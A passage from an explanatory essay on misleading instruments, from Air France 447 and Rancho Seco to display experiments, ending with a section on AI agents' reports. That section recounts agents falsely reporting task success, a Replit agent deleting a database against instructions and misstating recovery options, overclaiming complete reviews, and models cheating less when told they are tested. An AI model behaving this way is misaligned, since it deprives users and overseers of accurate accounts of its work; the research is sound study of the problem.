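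The silence does not explain why the crew did not respond during the first 54 seconds. AVweb reports that the pilots never mentioned the warning or the shaking as the aircraft approached the stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warning was false or mistook the shaking for a sign of flying too fast. They had just lost reliable airspeed readings, so they had some reason to distrust other instruments. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display, but it showed how far the nose was raised and how fast the aircraft was climbing or falling. The silence more likely hindered recovery than helped cause the stall.

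The BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), also on PPRuNe, quote this recommendation and a European certification rule that already addressed the problem for new designs. The rule requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack returns to about where the warning began.

### Rancho Seco

On 20 March 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an operator at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California was replacing a burnt-out bulb in a push-button when he dropped a bulb into the open fitting. The bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to part of the plant's "non-nuclear instrumentation", which measured temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels. The NRC's *Reactor Cooldown Rate Exceeds Limit Following Reactor Trip at Rancho Seco* says the power loss affected about two-thirds of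 the signals. These signals fed both the control-room displays and the automatic system that controlled the water supply to the steam generators.

The automatic system responded to the false signals by cutting the water supply to zero. The reactor overheated and shut down on high pressure. A backup pump started, but its valves stayed closed because the instruments wrongly showed enough water in the steam generators. Both generators boiled dry within nine minutes of the shutdown.

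A faulty instrument then ended the shortage by chance. The false level reading for one steam generator drifted low enough that the automatic system opened the water valve. Cold water entered, the reactor's pressure dropped, and an emergency system opened more valves. The operators had no reliable level readings, so they let the water run until power returned to the instruments, 70 minutes after the shutdown. By then the steam generators had overflowed into the steam pipes. The reactor coolant had cooled from 590°F to 285°F in about an hour, according to the NRC's *Rancho Seco Cooldown Incident of 3/20/78*.

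The automatic system worked as designed but used an incorrect value for the water level. A display that accurately showed this value would not have helped the operators. They also could not detect the error from their own gauges, because the gauges had lost the same power supply.

The operators still had some working instruments for pressure and pressurizer water level, which they used to control the coolant. But the NRC's analysis found that water could have reached the dry steam generators only if an instrument drifted in the right direction or an operator opened the valves while the gauges showed that the generators already contained water. No procedure at the time called for opening the valves then. In March 1980, an NRC memo concluded that the event could have damaged the core without any further failures.

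In February 1980, the Crystal River 3 reactor in Florida lost a 24-volt supply to its non-nuclear instrumentation while running at full power (NRC, *Information Notice No. 80-10*, 1980). A follow-up review proposed studying control-room readings that would remain available if this supply failed. The NRC recorded that nobody at the review's brainstorming session suggested another failure that would start a similar chain of events.

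### What accident reports can and cannot prove

Accident reports are most useful on physical mechanisms, because investigators can often test them. After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, tests at Raytheon confirmed that the receiver sent out estimated positions when its antenna cable was disconnected. Hager learned to produce Malfunction 54 on the Therac-25 at will. One confirmed case is enough to show that a design can mislead people, and engineers can look for the same flaw elsewhere without knowing how common it is. Holloway and Johnson (2006) argue that regularly reading accident reports also gives people a better sense of what unlikely events can do and of the limits of mathematical models.

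The evidence about what people saw and believed is weaker. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer described two comparisons with Loran-C that could hardly have given the result he remembered. The pilots of Air France 447 could not testify, which is partly why there are two explanations for their response to the stall warning. *Medical Devices* points out that the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated. Leveson and Turner relied on lawsuits, letters and government files, and they warn that these documents may contain errors.

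Investigators also know the outcome when they review an accident. SHP's *IOSH conference 2012 warp factor* (2012) quotes the psychologist James Reason as saying that in retrospect "all the lines of causality home in on the bad event", while the people involved could not see them converging. The NTSB's list of clues that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed is persuasive, but the investigators chose those clues because they knew where the ship was. They did not report how often lookouts on an ordinary night mention lights that turn out to be unimportant. Knowing this would help in judging the officer who ignored the red lights, though it would not excuse him for reporting a buoy he had not seen.

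Later events can also change how people judge an incident. The title of the NRC's record of Rancho Seco describes the event as a breach of the reactor's cooling-rate limit. The 1980 memo called the same event a "newly-discovered close call", two years after it happened and one year after the Three Mile Island accident had shown how such events could end.

Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, says that political and practical pressures affect investigations, as hindsight does. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that deadlines and budgets often limit the analysis, and that investigators looking for someone to blame may accept that person's actions as the cause. Johnson, in *Improving Accident Reports*, finds that reports often contain fallacious arguments and may ignore contradictory evidence. These problems affect the physical findings less than the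 judgements about which causes mattered most.

Even faultless reports cannot show how dangerous misleading displays are in general, because people choose the cases by their outcome. Suppose investigators describe ten accidents in which a frozen screen misled the crew. If screens froze 1,000 times in the same period, one freeze in 100 led to an accident, but if they froze 100,000 times, only one in 10,000 did. The ten reports would be identical either way. To find out how much harm the frozen screens added, one would also need to know how often crews with working screens had accidents in similar conditions.

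The reports describe some of the harmless events. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same software error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses, sometimes three times a week when new students were using the machine, because separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Nobody connected the fuses with the software until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents. At Texas City, the liquid had risen too high in most earlier start-ups of the tower, and neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated.

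Most harmless events go unrecorded, and so do many harmful ones. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. Voluntary reporting schemes collect more events, but the National Academy of Engineering's *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (2004) says little is known about when and why people decide to report. People also have to notice a fault before they can report it. At Texas City, nobody noticed when the backup alarm failed to sound during the night shift, so nobody reported the failure or requested a repair.

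## Experiments with faulty sensors and stated uncertainty

Experimenters can make an instrument fail for some participants and not for others. They can also count the people who cope with the failure, whom accident reports mostly leave out. However, experiments are less realistic, since many of the participants in the studies below were students working on simplified simulators with nothing at stake.

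### A false display next to a true one

The simplest test puts two displays of the same quantity on one screen and makes one of them false. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, did this with 181 psychology students, who ran a simulated juice factory. At each step, a student chose to send zero to seven gallons from each of two holding tanks into a mixing tank. They had to make 150 gallons quickly without overheating the mixing tank. The screen showed each tank's temperature by both the colour of its liquid and a gauge needle.

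Each student practised with only one of the two displays. The researchers then explained the other, said it gave the same information, and told the students to switch if either display gave them trouble. In the failure groups, about halfway through each of three rounds, one display began to show the liquid in the holding tanks as cool, whatever its actual temperature.

| Practised with | Display that failed | Finished round 1 | Finished round 2 | Finished round 3 |
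|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Colours | Neither | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Gauges | Neither | 66% | 62% | 69% |

When the unfamiliar display failed, students did about as well as those with no failure, so the familiar display alone was enough to run the factory. When the familiar display failed, few students finished the first round, and no more than half finished the third.

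The students had enough information to work out which display was wrong. The mismatch showed only that one of them was wrong, as with the two vanes on the 737 MAX, but the mixing tank provided a third source of evidence by growing hotter when supposedly cool liquid flowed in. In a second experiment, with 36 students, the researchers timed each decision and found that students did not slow down after the display failed. Students who lost a round tended to add less liquid at each step in the next one, which delayed the overheating but did not prevent it.

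The participants may not have noticed the mismatch. Youmans and Ohlsson (2006) tested this in *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure* with 102 students who had all practised with the colours. For a third of them, the colours failed and a warning then paused the simulation, drew arrows between the mismatched displays and showed the message "Potential Color/Gauge Mismatch" in two places. The warning reappeared at every later step.

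The warning did not help. In the first round, 88% of students with two working displays finished, compared with 38% of those whose colours failed without a warning and 32% of those whose colours failed with one. In the third round, the figures were 88%, 53% and 32%. Each group had only 34 students, so the third-round gap between the two failure groups could be due to chance. The first-round figures are compatible with a benefit from the warning of up to about 17 percentage points, but that would still be far too small to make up for the failed display.

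It is less clear whether the students took in the warning. Youmans and Ohlsson say that it slowed their decisions in the first round and that the effect then faded. But the difference in how the groups' timing changed was statistically significant only in the second round. Training did not solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, students first practised working out which of the two displays was faulty. They then did somewhat better in every condition, but were hardly more willing to switch.

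Like the AOA DISAGREE alert on the 737 MAX, the juice factory's warning did not show which reading was wrong. The experiment therefore gives some support to the doubt that a working alert would have saved either aircraft. It does not affect the better argument for the alert, which concerns maintenance on the ground. Unlike these students, pilots have practised with both sets of instruments and have checklists for when the two disagree.

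### Drawing the physical relations

In the juice factory, the student had to notice that two readings were inconsistent. Vicente and Rasmussen, who developed *ecological interface design*, objected to the usual display of one indicator per sensor, which leaves operators to work out how the readings fit together. An ecological display draws the physical relations between the readings, so a reading that breaks one of them stands out.

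Take a tank that receives 10 litres of water a second and releases 6. Its contents should grow by 4 litres a second. The display could draw the expected growth as one sloping line and the growth measured by the level gauge as another. If the gauge shows a growth of only 1 litre a second, the lines separate:

unexplained flow = inflow − outflow − measured growth = 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 litres a second

At Texas City, a display like this would have put a large net inflow next to a falling level.

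The operator still has to find out why 3 litres seem to be missing. The tank could be leaking, the inflow meter could be reading 3 litres too high, the outflow meter could be reading 3 litres too low, or the level gauge could be faulty. The operator can't tell from a single broken relation whether the fault is in the plant or in a sensor. A second relation can narrow the choice. For example, if the inflow meter is wrong, a heat balance that uses the same meter should be wrong too.

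The check depends on having enough sensors. Suppose the designer leaves out the outflow meter and has the software calculate outflow as inflow minus measured growth, here 10 − 1 = 9. The unexplained flow is then always zero, because the software assumes that the relation holds. A leak or a faulty gauge would not separate the lines, so the operator would still see a balanced tank.

Engineers have made opposite predictions about how people would cope with bad sensors on such displays, and Bijsterbosch (2015) describes both in *Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Operators might find faults more easily because the display shows which relations have broken, or they might mistake the displayed state for the actual one because the picture is so easy to read. Some control engineers would instead have software diagnose faults by comparing the readings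 with a model. Advocates of ecological displays reply that such software works only for the faults its designers foresaw, and that people have to handle the rest.

In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Dal Vernon Reising (1999) tested the displays on a simulated pasteurisation plant. The conventional alternative was a *mimic display*, a diagram of the pipes and equipment with the readings written on it. Sensor failures did not harm people's control of the plant in steady operation with either display. The ecological display seemed to help them diagnose faults when each relation had its own sensors. When the software derived the relations from measurements made further away, people using the ecological display still did better at detecting faults and reasoning about them in general, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither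 display was better.

In 2004, Reising and Penelope Sanderson reported a comparison of the two displays with minimal and with fuller instrumentation. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set of sensors. But removing sensors worsened diagnosis more with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram. With minimal instrumentation, diagnoses were slightly worse with the ecological display, although the difference was not statistically significant. The tank example suggests that one reason may be that calculated values can hide the inconsistency the operator needs to see.

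In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of a simulated heating and water-flow process. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with another display at every level of noise. Their process also had fewer and shorter swings around the target.

This shows that a moderately unreliable ecological display can still be useful, but not that people noticed the unreliability. Someone can control a process well by averaging out a jittery reading, without asking what is wrong with the sensor. Noise is also easier to notice than the faults in most of the accidents. A jittering needle looks odd, whereas the indicator light at Three Mile Island stayed dark and the Texas City gauge drifted slowly in a direction the operator expected.

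Bijsterbosch summarises an experiment by Burns (2000) that asked people to find faulty sensors in a simulated coal-fired power station with 402 variables. Placing related readings close together helped people detect sensor faults sooner. Also showing those readings at the same time helped people work out what the fault was. The two valve indicators at Davis-Besse in 1985 were neither close together nor easy to compare.

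### Displays that state uncertainty

An automatic system can also show people how far to trust it. Most of the experiments on this concern cars, and some early ones studied adaptive cruise control. It holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, but it has limited braking force, and its sensor can stop detecting the car ahead.

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee built an ecological display that combined the time gap to the car ahead, the time until a collision at current speeds, and how fast the distance was changing. In a driving simulator, they made the cruise control fail in two ways. In heavy traffic, the car ahead braked harder than the cruise control could match, and in rain the sensor failed. In traffic, drivers with the display were more likely to switch the cruise control off before it reached its limit, and they braked sooner and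 more consistently when it did.

The traffic result is what one would expect from a display of this kind. When the problem was the braking limit, the sensor still measured the gap correctly, so the display could show the gap closing. When the sensor fails, the display no longer has the measurements it is drawn from. The driver then needs a plain statement that the sensor has failed, and a view of the road.

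Other researchers have displayed the automation's confidence instead of the measurements behind it. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, added a symbol that appeared when an automated car was uncertain. In their simulator, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger time margin before a collision when the automation failed. They also better understood that the automation could fail, yet rated it more trustworthy.

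Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, examines the same question for drivers who are busy with something else. In one simulator study, a stylised heartbeat and a number showed the automation's uncertainty while drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers looked at the road more when the uncertainty rose, and they took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task. These are real drawbacks in a system meant to let people do other things, though drivers are still meant to look up sometimes.

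A symbol like this is only as good as the automation's ability to recognise its own difficulties. Suppose, for illustration, that a car mishandles one stretch of road in 100, and that the symbol appears on 80% of those stretches and on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 stretches:

| Symbol | Handled correctly | Mishandled | Chance of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 495 | 80 | about 14% |
| Off | 9,405 | 20 | about 0.2% |

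A driver who looks up when the symbol appears will be watching during 80 of the 100 failures. The other 20 happen without the symbol, and a driver who has learned to rely on it may be less ready for them than one who never had it.

In simulators, the researchers decide when the automation fails and when the display shows uncertainty. Their results therefore show how drivers respond to a useful uncertainty signal, but not how often a real car could provide one.

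On the *Royal Majesty* and Air France 447, the equipment had already marked or rejected data as invalid, so a display could have shown the crews that the data was suspect. On the Lion Air aircraft, the bad vane's data looked valid, so a confidence display driven by MCAS alone would have shown high confidence as the software pushed the nose down. Only a comparison with the second vane could have lowered the displayed confidence.

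### Displays that show the automation's belief

Showing people a belief that may be wrong can also be useful. For example, the controller of the mobile robot described at the beginning assumes that the stabiliser legs are out. Someone standing next to the robot can see that a leg has jammed, but can't see what the controller assumes. If the screen reads "legs extended", that person can spot the contradiction and stop the robot before it moves its arm. The same screen would only mislead someone in another building with no camera.

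Bijsterbosch's experiment at Delft reproduced the first situation in air traffic control. Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, supervised automation that advised them how to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart. When they selected an aircraft, a diagram showed which speeds and headings would lead to a conflict. Each nearby aircraft blocked off a triangle of the diagram, and the triangle pointed roughly towards that aircraft's position on the radar screen.

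The triangles came from positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the symbols on the radar screen came from the radar. Participants could therefore compare the data behind the advice with an independent measurement of the same aircraft. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its actual one, so its triangle pointed to the wrong place and left a gap in the diagram that looked safe but was not. The mismatch was easiest to see at close range, because an error of that size, seen from the side, shifts the direction by about 21° at 20 miles but by less than 9° at 50.

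For half the participants, the screen also highlighted an aircraft's triangle when they pointed at the aircraft, and the aircraft when they clicked on its triangle. In the more complex traffic, this group was more likely to identify the aircraft with the false position and explain the error. The result was only just statistically significant, with eight people in each group and many outcomes tested, so it needs repeating.

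Participants who found the fault did not reliably reject the advice based on it. In the faulty runs, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong, and both groups often accepted the wrong advice, partly because they could steer an aircraft by hand only after the automation had given advice about it. Ten of the sixteen participants treated the advice mainly as a way to take control, and pressed "accept" before giving their own instructions. Others noticed that something was wrong but misread the error as sideways instead of lengthwise. They thought the advice was inefficient rather than unsafe, and accepted it with a small correction that did not solve the problem.

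The extra aid also had drawbacks in the simpler traffic. The group that had it took longer to respond when there was a fault, and agreed less with the automation's advice whether or not it was sound. Lower agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who can see more of the alternatives may have good reasons to prefer one of their own, but it reduces the benefit of automated advice. The experimenters had warned participants that position errors could occur and told them to inspect the advice carefully, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no such reminder.

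Drivers can see the actual situation even better than these controllers could, because they can look through the windscreen. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The videos included the instrument panel, which showed what each system was doing. Most participants could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead, but many had difficulty when the car had not detected a vehicle that was there. A display of the automation's belief should be most valuable in that case. Brief training helped people recognise when lane centring had become inactive, though they often could not say why.

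One remedy is to make people check the facts before they receive advice. *Fault management in supervisory control* describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support tools. Both tools recommended the same corrective actions, but one did so directly and the other required students to enter the symptom values first. Students who received the advice directly took more incorrect actions. Entering the values took more effort, but it ensured that students had looked at the readings on which the advice was based.

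Such a requirement would have suited the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers had other ways to check the map but trusted it over what they saw. It would not have been enough at Rancho Seco, where the operators' water-level gauges had failed along with the automatic system's inputs.

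## AI agents' reports compared with the actual result

The controllers in these experiments could look at a radar screen and the drivers could look at the road, but people who give a task to an AI agent often see only the agent's account of what it did.

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses other software, such as a booking system or a computer's file manager. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. After its last command, the model writes a report for the user. That report is a display, but the model generates it like the rest of its text, and no sensor or database drives it directly.

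The reply to a command isn't always a measurement. If an agent sends "cancel booking 417", the reply "request received" confirms only that the command arrived. If the agent then fetches the booking and reads "cancelled", it has measured the actual state. An engineer could read the valve computer's belief from its memory. But an agent's belief about its progress, if it has a settled one, is spread across the numbers inside the model, so nobody can simply compare the agent's report with that belief.

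### Two incidents in July 2025

In July 2025, a product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. By his own account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When Windows moves a file to a folder that does not exist, it can rename the file instead. Each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before it. The agent reported that the move had succeeded, and found the loss only when he asked it to undo the move. He blamed the agent's failure to check that the folder existed.

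The same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to make changes without permission. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored because Replit's rollback function did not cover the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

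Gemini CLI made the same mistake as the robot controller that assumes its stabiliser legs are out because it has sent the command to extend them. The Replit agent's statement, by contrast, was about a command that the agent had apparently not tried. It was also too pessimistic. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data that he could still recover.

### Measuring false success

*False success* is an agent's statement that a task is complete when the system it worked on shows that it is not. Researchers measure it in test environments whose actual state they can inspect afterwards. Suppose the task is to cancel a flight and refund $686. The test's designers specify what the database should contain at the end, and a program compares this with the actual contents. If the refund is missing, the run is a false success when the agent reports in its last message that it made the refund,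 and an honest failure when the agent admits that it could not.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". The agents claimed success in about 36% of the failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear. A manual check of 200 messages matched this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

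False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These percentages describe failed runs only. A customer who reads that a refund has gone through needs to know how often such messages are false, which also depends on how often the agents succeed:

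| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Chance that a report of success is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and leaves out the unclear messages. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may be why so few false claims occurred there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks allowed such a check and it produced only 15 false successes.

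Advani's other source was AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of those they wrote "success". The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The figures also leave out failed runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, so the share among all failures would be lower.

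When agents failed an AppWorld task and reported a status, they falsely claimed success 88% of the time on the easiest tasks and 70% of the time on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had issued 23 commands on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Many of those claiming success had looked things up without changing anything.

A check of the final state can also miss violations, because an agent can skip a mandatory policy check or invent a message to the customer and still leave the database as required. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of tau2-bench that found such violations in 27% to 78% of recorded successes.

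### Why AI judges missed it

A company whose agents handle thousands of conversations can't have people read them all, so it may ask another language model to judge whether each task was completed. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. They were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64. Giving it the full specification of the correct result did not help.

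Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on confident language. Three of them rated runs that ended in words like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. But the closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

Advani counts the judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, as a second failure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then tested whether their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

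A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases are common in false successes, and scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. When Advani trained the program on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. The program relies on wording and does not check the database, so a change in an agent's style could defeat it. Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs to check.

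### Reports on unfinished work

Some tasks, such as reviewing documents, leave no database entry that would show whether the agent did the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues therefore compared agents' reports with the record of the commands the agents ran. They gave twelve models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. Each task's files were short enough for every model to take in all at once. A file counted as covered if the agent had read even one line found only in that file.

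In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Another model then classified what the agent had told the user about its coverage. Results for four of the models show how differently they handled the gap:

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
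| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Across all the models, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review, and 366 runs covered every file. Even if all 366 had claimed a complete review, more than half of such claims would have been false.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned their users.

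Requiring agents to split the work among several helper agents increased the number of complete reviews. But agents still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. An agent that delegates work must rely on its helpers' reports as well as its own record, and Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

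The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered collections of files after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. They cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions as evidence from ordinary work. Inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in that study, but this doesn't show how many sessions included such an episode.

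### Finishing without reporting it

Agents can also err in the other direction. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent saw only the view from its own position, and the simulator did not tell it whether an action had worked. The agent had to end each task with a report. A program checked the actual state of the simulated house and whether the report matched it.

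Two models reached the goal about equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL in only 17.4%. In about half of the tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around the house.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reached the goal in only 25.2% of tasks, and 69.9% of all its runs ended with a report that contradicted the actual state. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, did so in 24.6%.

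Some false reports came from tasks that required no change to the house. When GPT-5.4 only had to report whether an object was on or off, or open or closed, it met the simulator's condition in 92.8% of runs, but it both met the condition and gave the right answer in only 72.0%.

Chen and colleagues then added two signals to show the agent when an object was out of reach or its path was blocked. These signals are close to the feedback on a command's effect that Leveson recommends. With them, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often, and its false reports fell by 9.2 points. But better feedback can also remove many false reports without making the agent much more useful. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, while its correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. It worked for longer before reporting and ran out of steps more often.

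### A wrong belief or a wrong report

A model that reports a false success may believe the task is complete, as Gemini CLI apparently did after its command to create a folder failed. Alternatively, it may believe the task is incomplete but report that it is complete, or it may have no definite belief and write a confident ending because tasks usually end that way. Better feedback should correct a wrong belief, but it won't help if the model already has the right belief and misreports it.

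For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. They note that the model might have misjudged the situation, or might use the report as a default way to stop. Comparing reports with databases or files can't distinguish these cases.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models on tasks that the agent could not complete as asked, for example because a file was missing, and on similar tasks that it could complete. The final report wrongly claimed completion in 940 of 3,210 runs. At each step, the researchers recorded the model's *internal representations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used these to train a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to predict whether the final report would make this false claim.

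On unseen tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for AI judges that read the reports and, in some versions, the agent's steps. In runs that ended in a false report, the probe already predicted a higher risk while the agent was working.

This result has simpler explanations, though it might mean that the models detected their failure and then concealed it. Xu and colleagues trained the probe to predict a false report, not to detect what the model represented about the task. Part of the signal comes from the first step, when the agent hasn't done anything yet and so can't have detected a failure. There, the probe must be using something about the task or the instructions that makes a false report likely. Without the first step, the AUROC for Qwen3-14B falls from 0.92 to 0.87. All the false reports also came from the impossible tasks, so any other difference between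 the two sets of tasks could have helped the probe. Xu and colleagues do not infer an intention to deceive.

A more direct test would be to train a probe to detect whether a task is complete, using only runs with accurate reports, and then apply it to runs where the agent wrongly reported success. An "incomplete" result would suggest that the report misstated the model's belief, while a "complete" result would suggest that the model wrongly believed the task was complete.

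In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrongly claimed completion in 73.6% of impossible tasks when it had no special instructions about honesty. Asking it at the start to report failures and limitations reduced this to 33.1%. The request gave the model no new information about problems such as a missing file, so many of the original reports were probably less accurate than it could have made them. This evidence is indirect, however, and the request may also have led the model to look more carefully.

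Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a review. When the predicted risk was high, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against its own record. This reduced the rate of false reports from 73.6% to 16.4% without the honesty request, and to 9.8% with it. The agents' records evidently held enough information to correct most of the false reports. The experiment counted only false claims of completion, so it doesn't show how often the review made agents doubt work they had done properly.

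### What developers publish

AI companies publish their own test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, on 1 September 2026. Its summary describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but gives no rate. The model is nevertheless less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, since it more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low.

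Anthropic announced the next versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reported tentative results from outside the company. On a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the grading system had marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its solutions were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did. The model had written the code itself, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the error.

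In another of peralice's tests, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. If models also report more carefully when they recognise a test, developers' results will understate the problem in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that, for its alignment tests in general, the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

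### How far an agent's report resembles a command indicator

Some agents' reports are as uninformative as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. Two agent designs in AppWorld's data always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. Advani left them out of the 75.8% figure for that reason.

Most reports are more informative than a command light. On tau2-bench, about 36% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. If every successful run also ended with one, the likelihood ratio is 0.36, and a claim of success lowers the estimated chance that the run failed from 17.5% to about 7%. On the same assumption, the ratio is 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reports are only slightly more informative than a command light.

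This variation makes an agent's report harder to interpret than a command light. An engineer can tell from a wiring diagram which faults the light will miss, and the answer holds until someone rewires the circuit. Researchers have to measure an agent's ratio because they can't work it out from the agent's design, and the result may not hold for a new model, a different kind of task or a reworded instruction.

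The information can also get lost at a different point than it did at Three Mile Island. In the file reviews, the agent's record already showed which files it had read, but the report didn't match the record. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot ignored the receiver's "invalid" mark. Another sensor would not have fixed either display. For a file review, an ordinary program could print the list of opened files next to the agent's report, without passing the list through the model.

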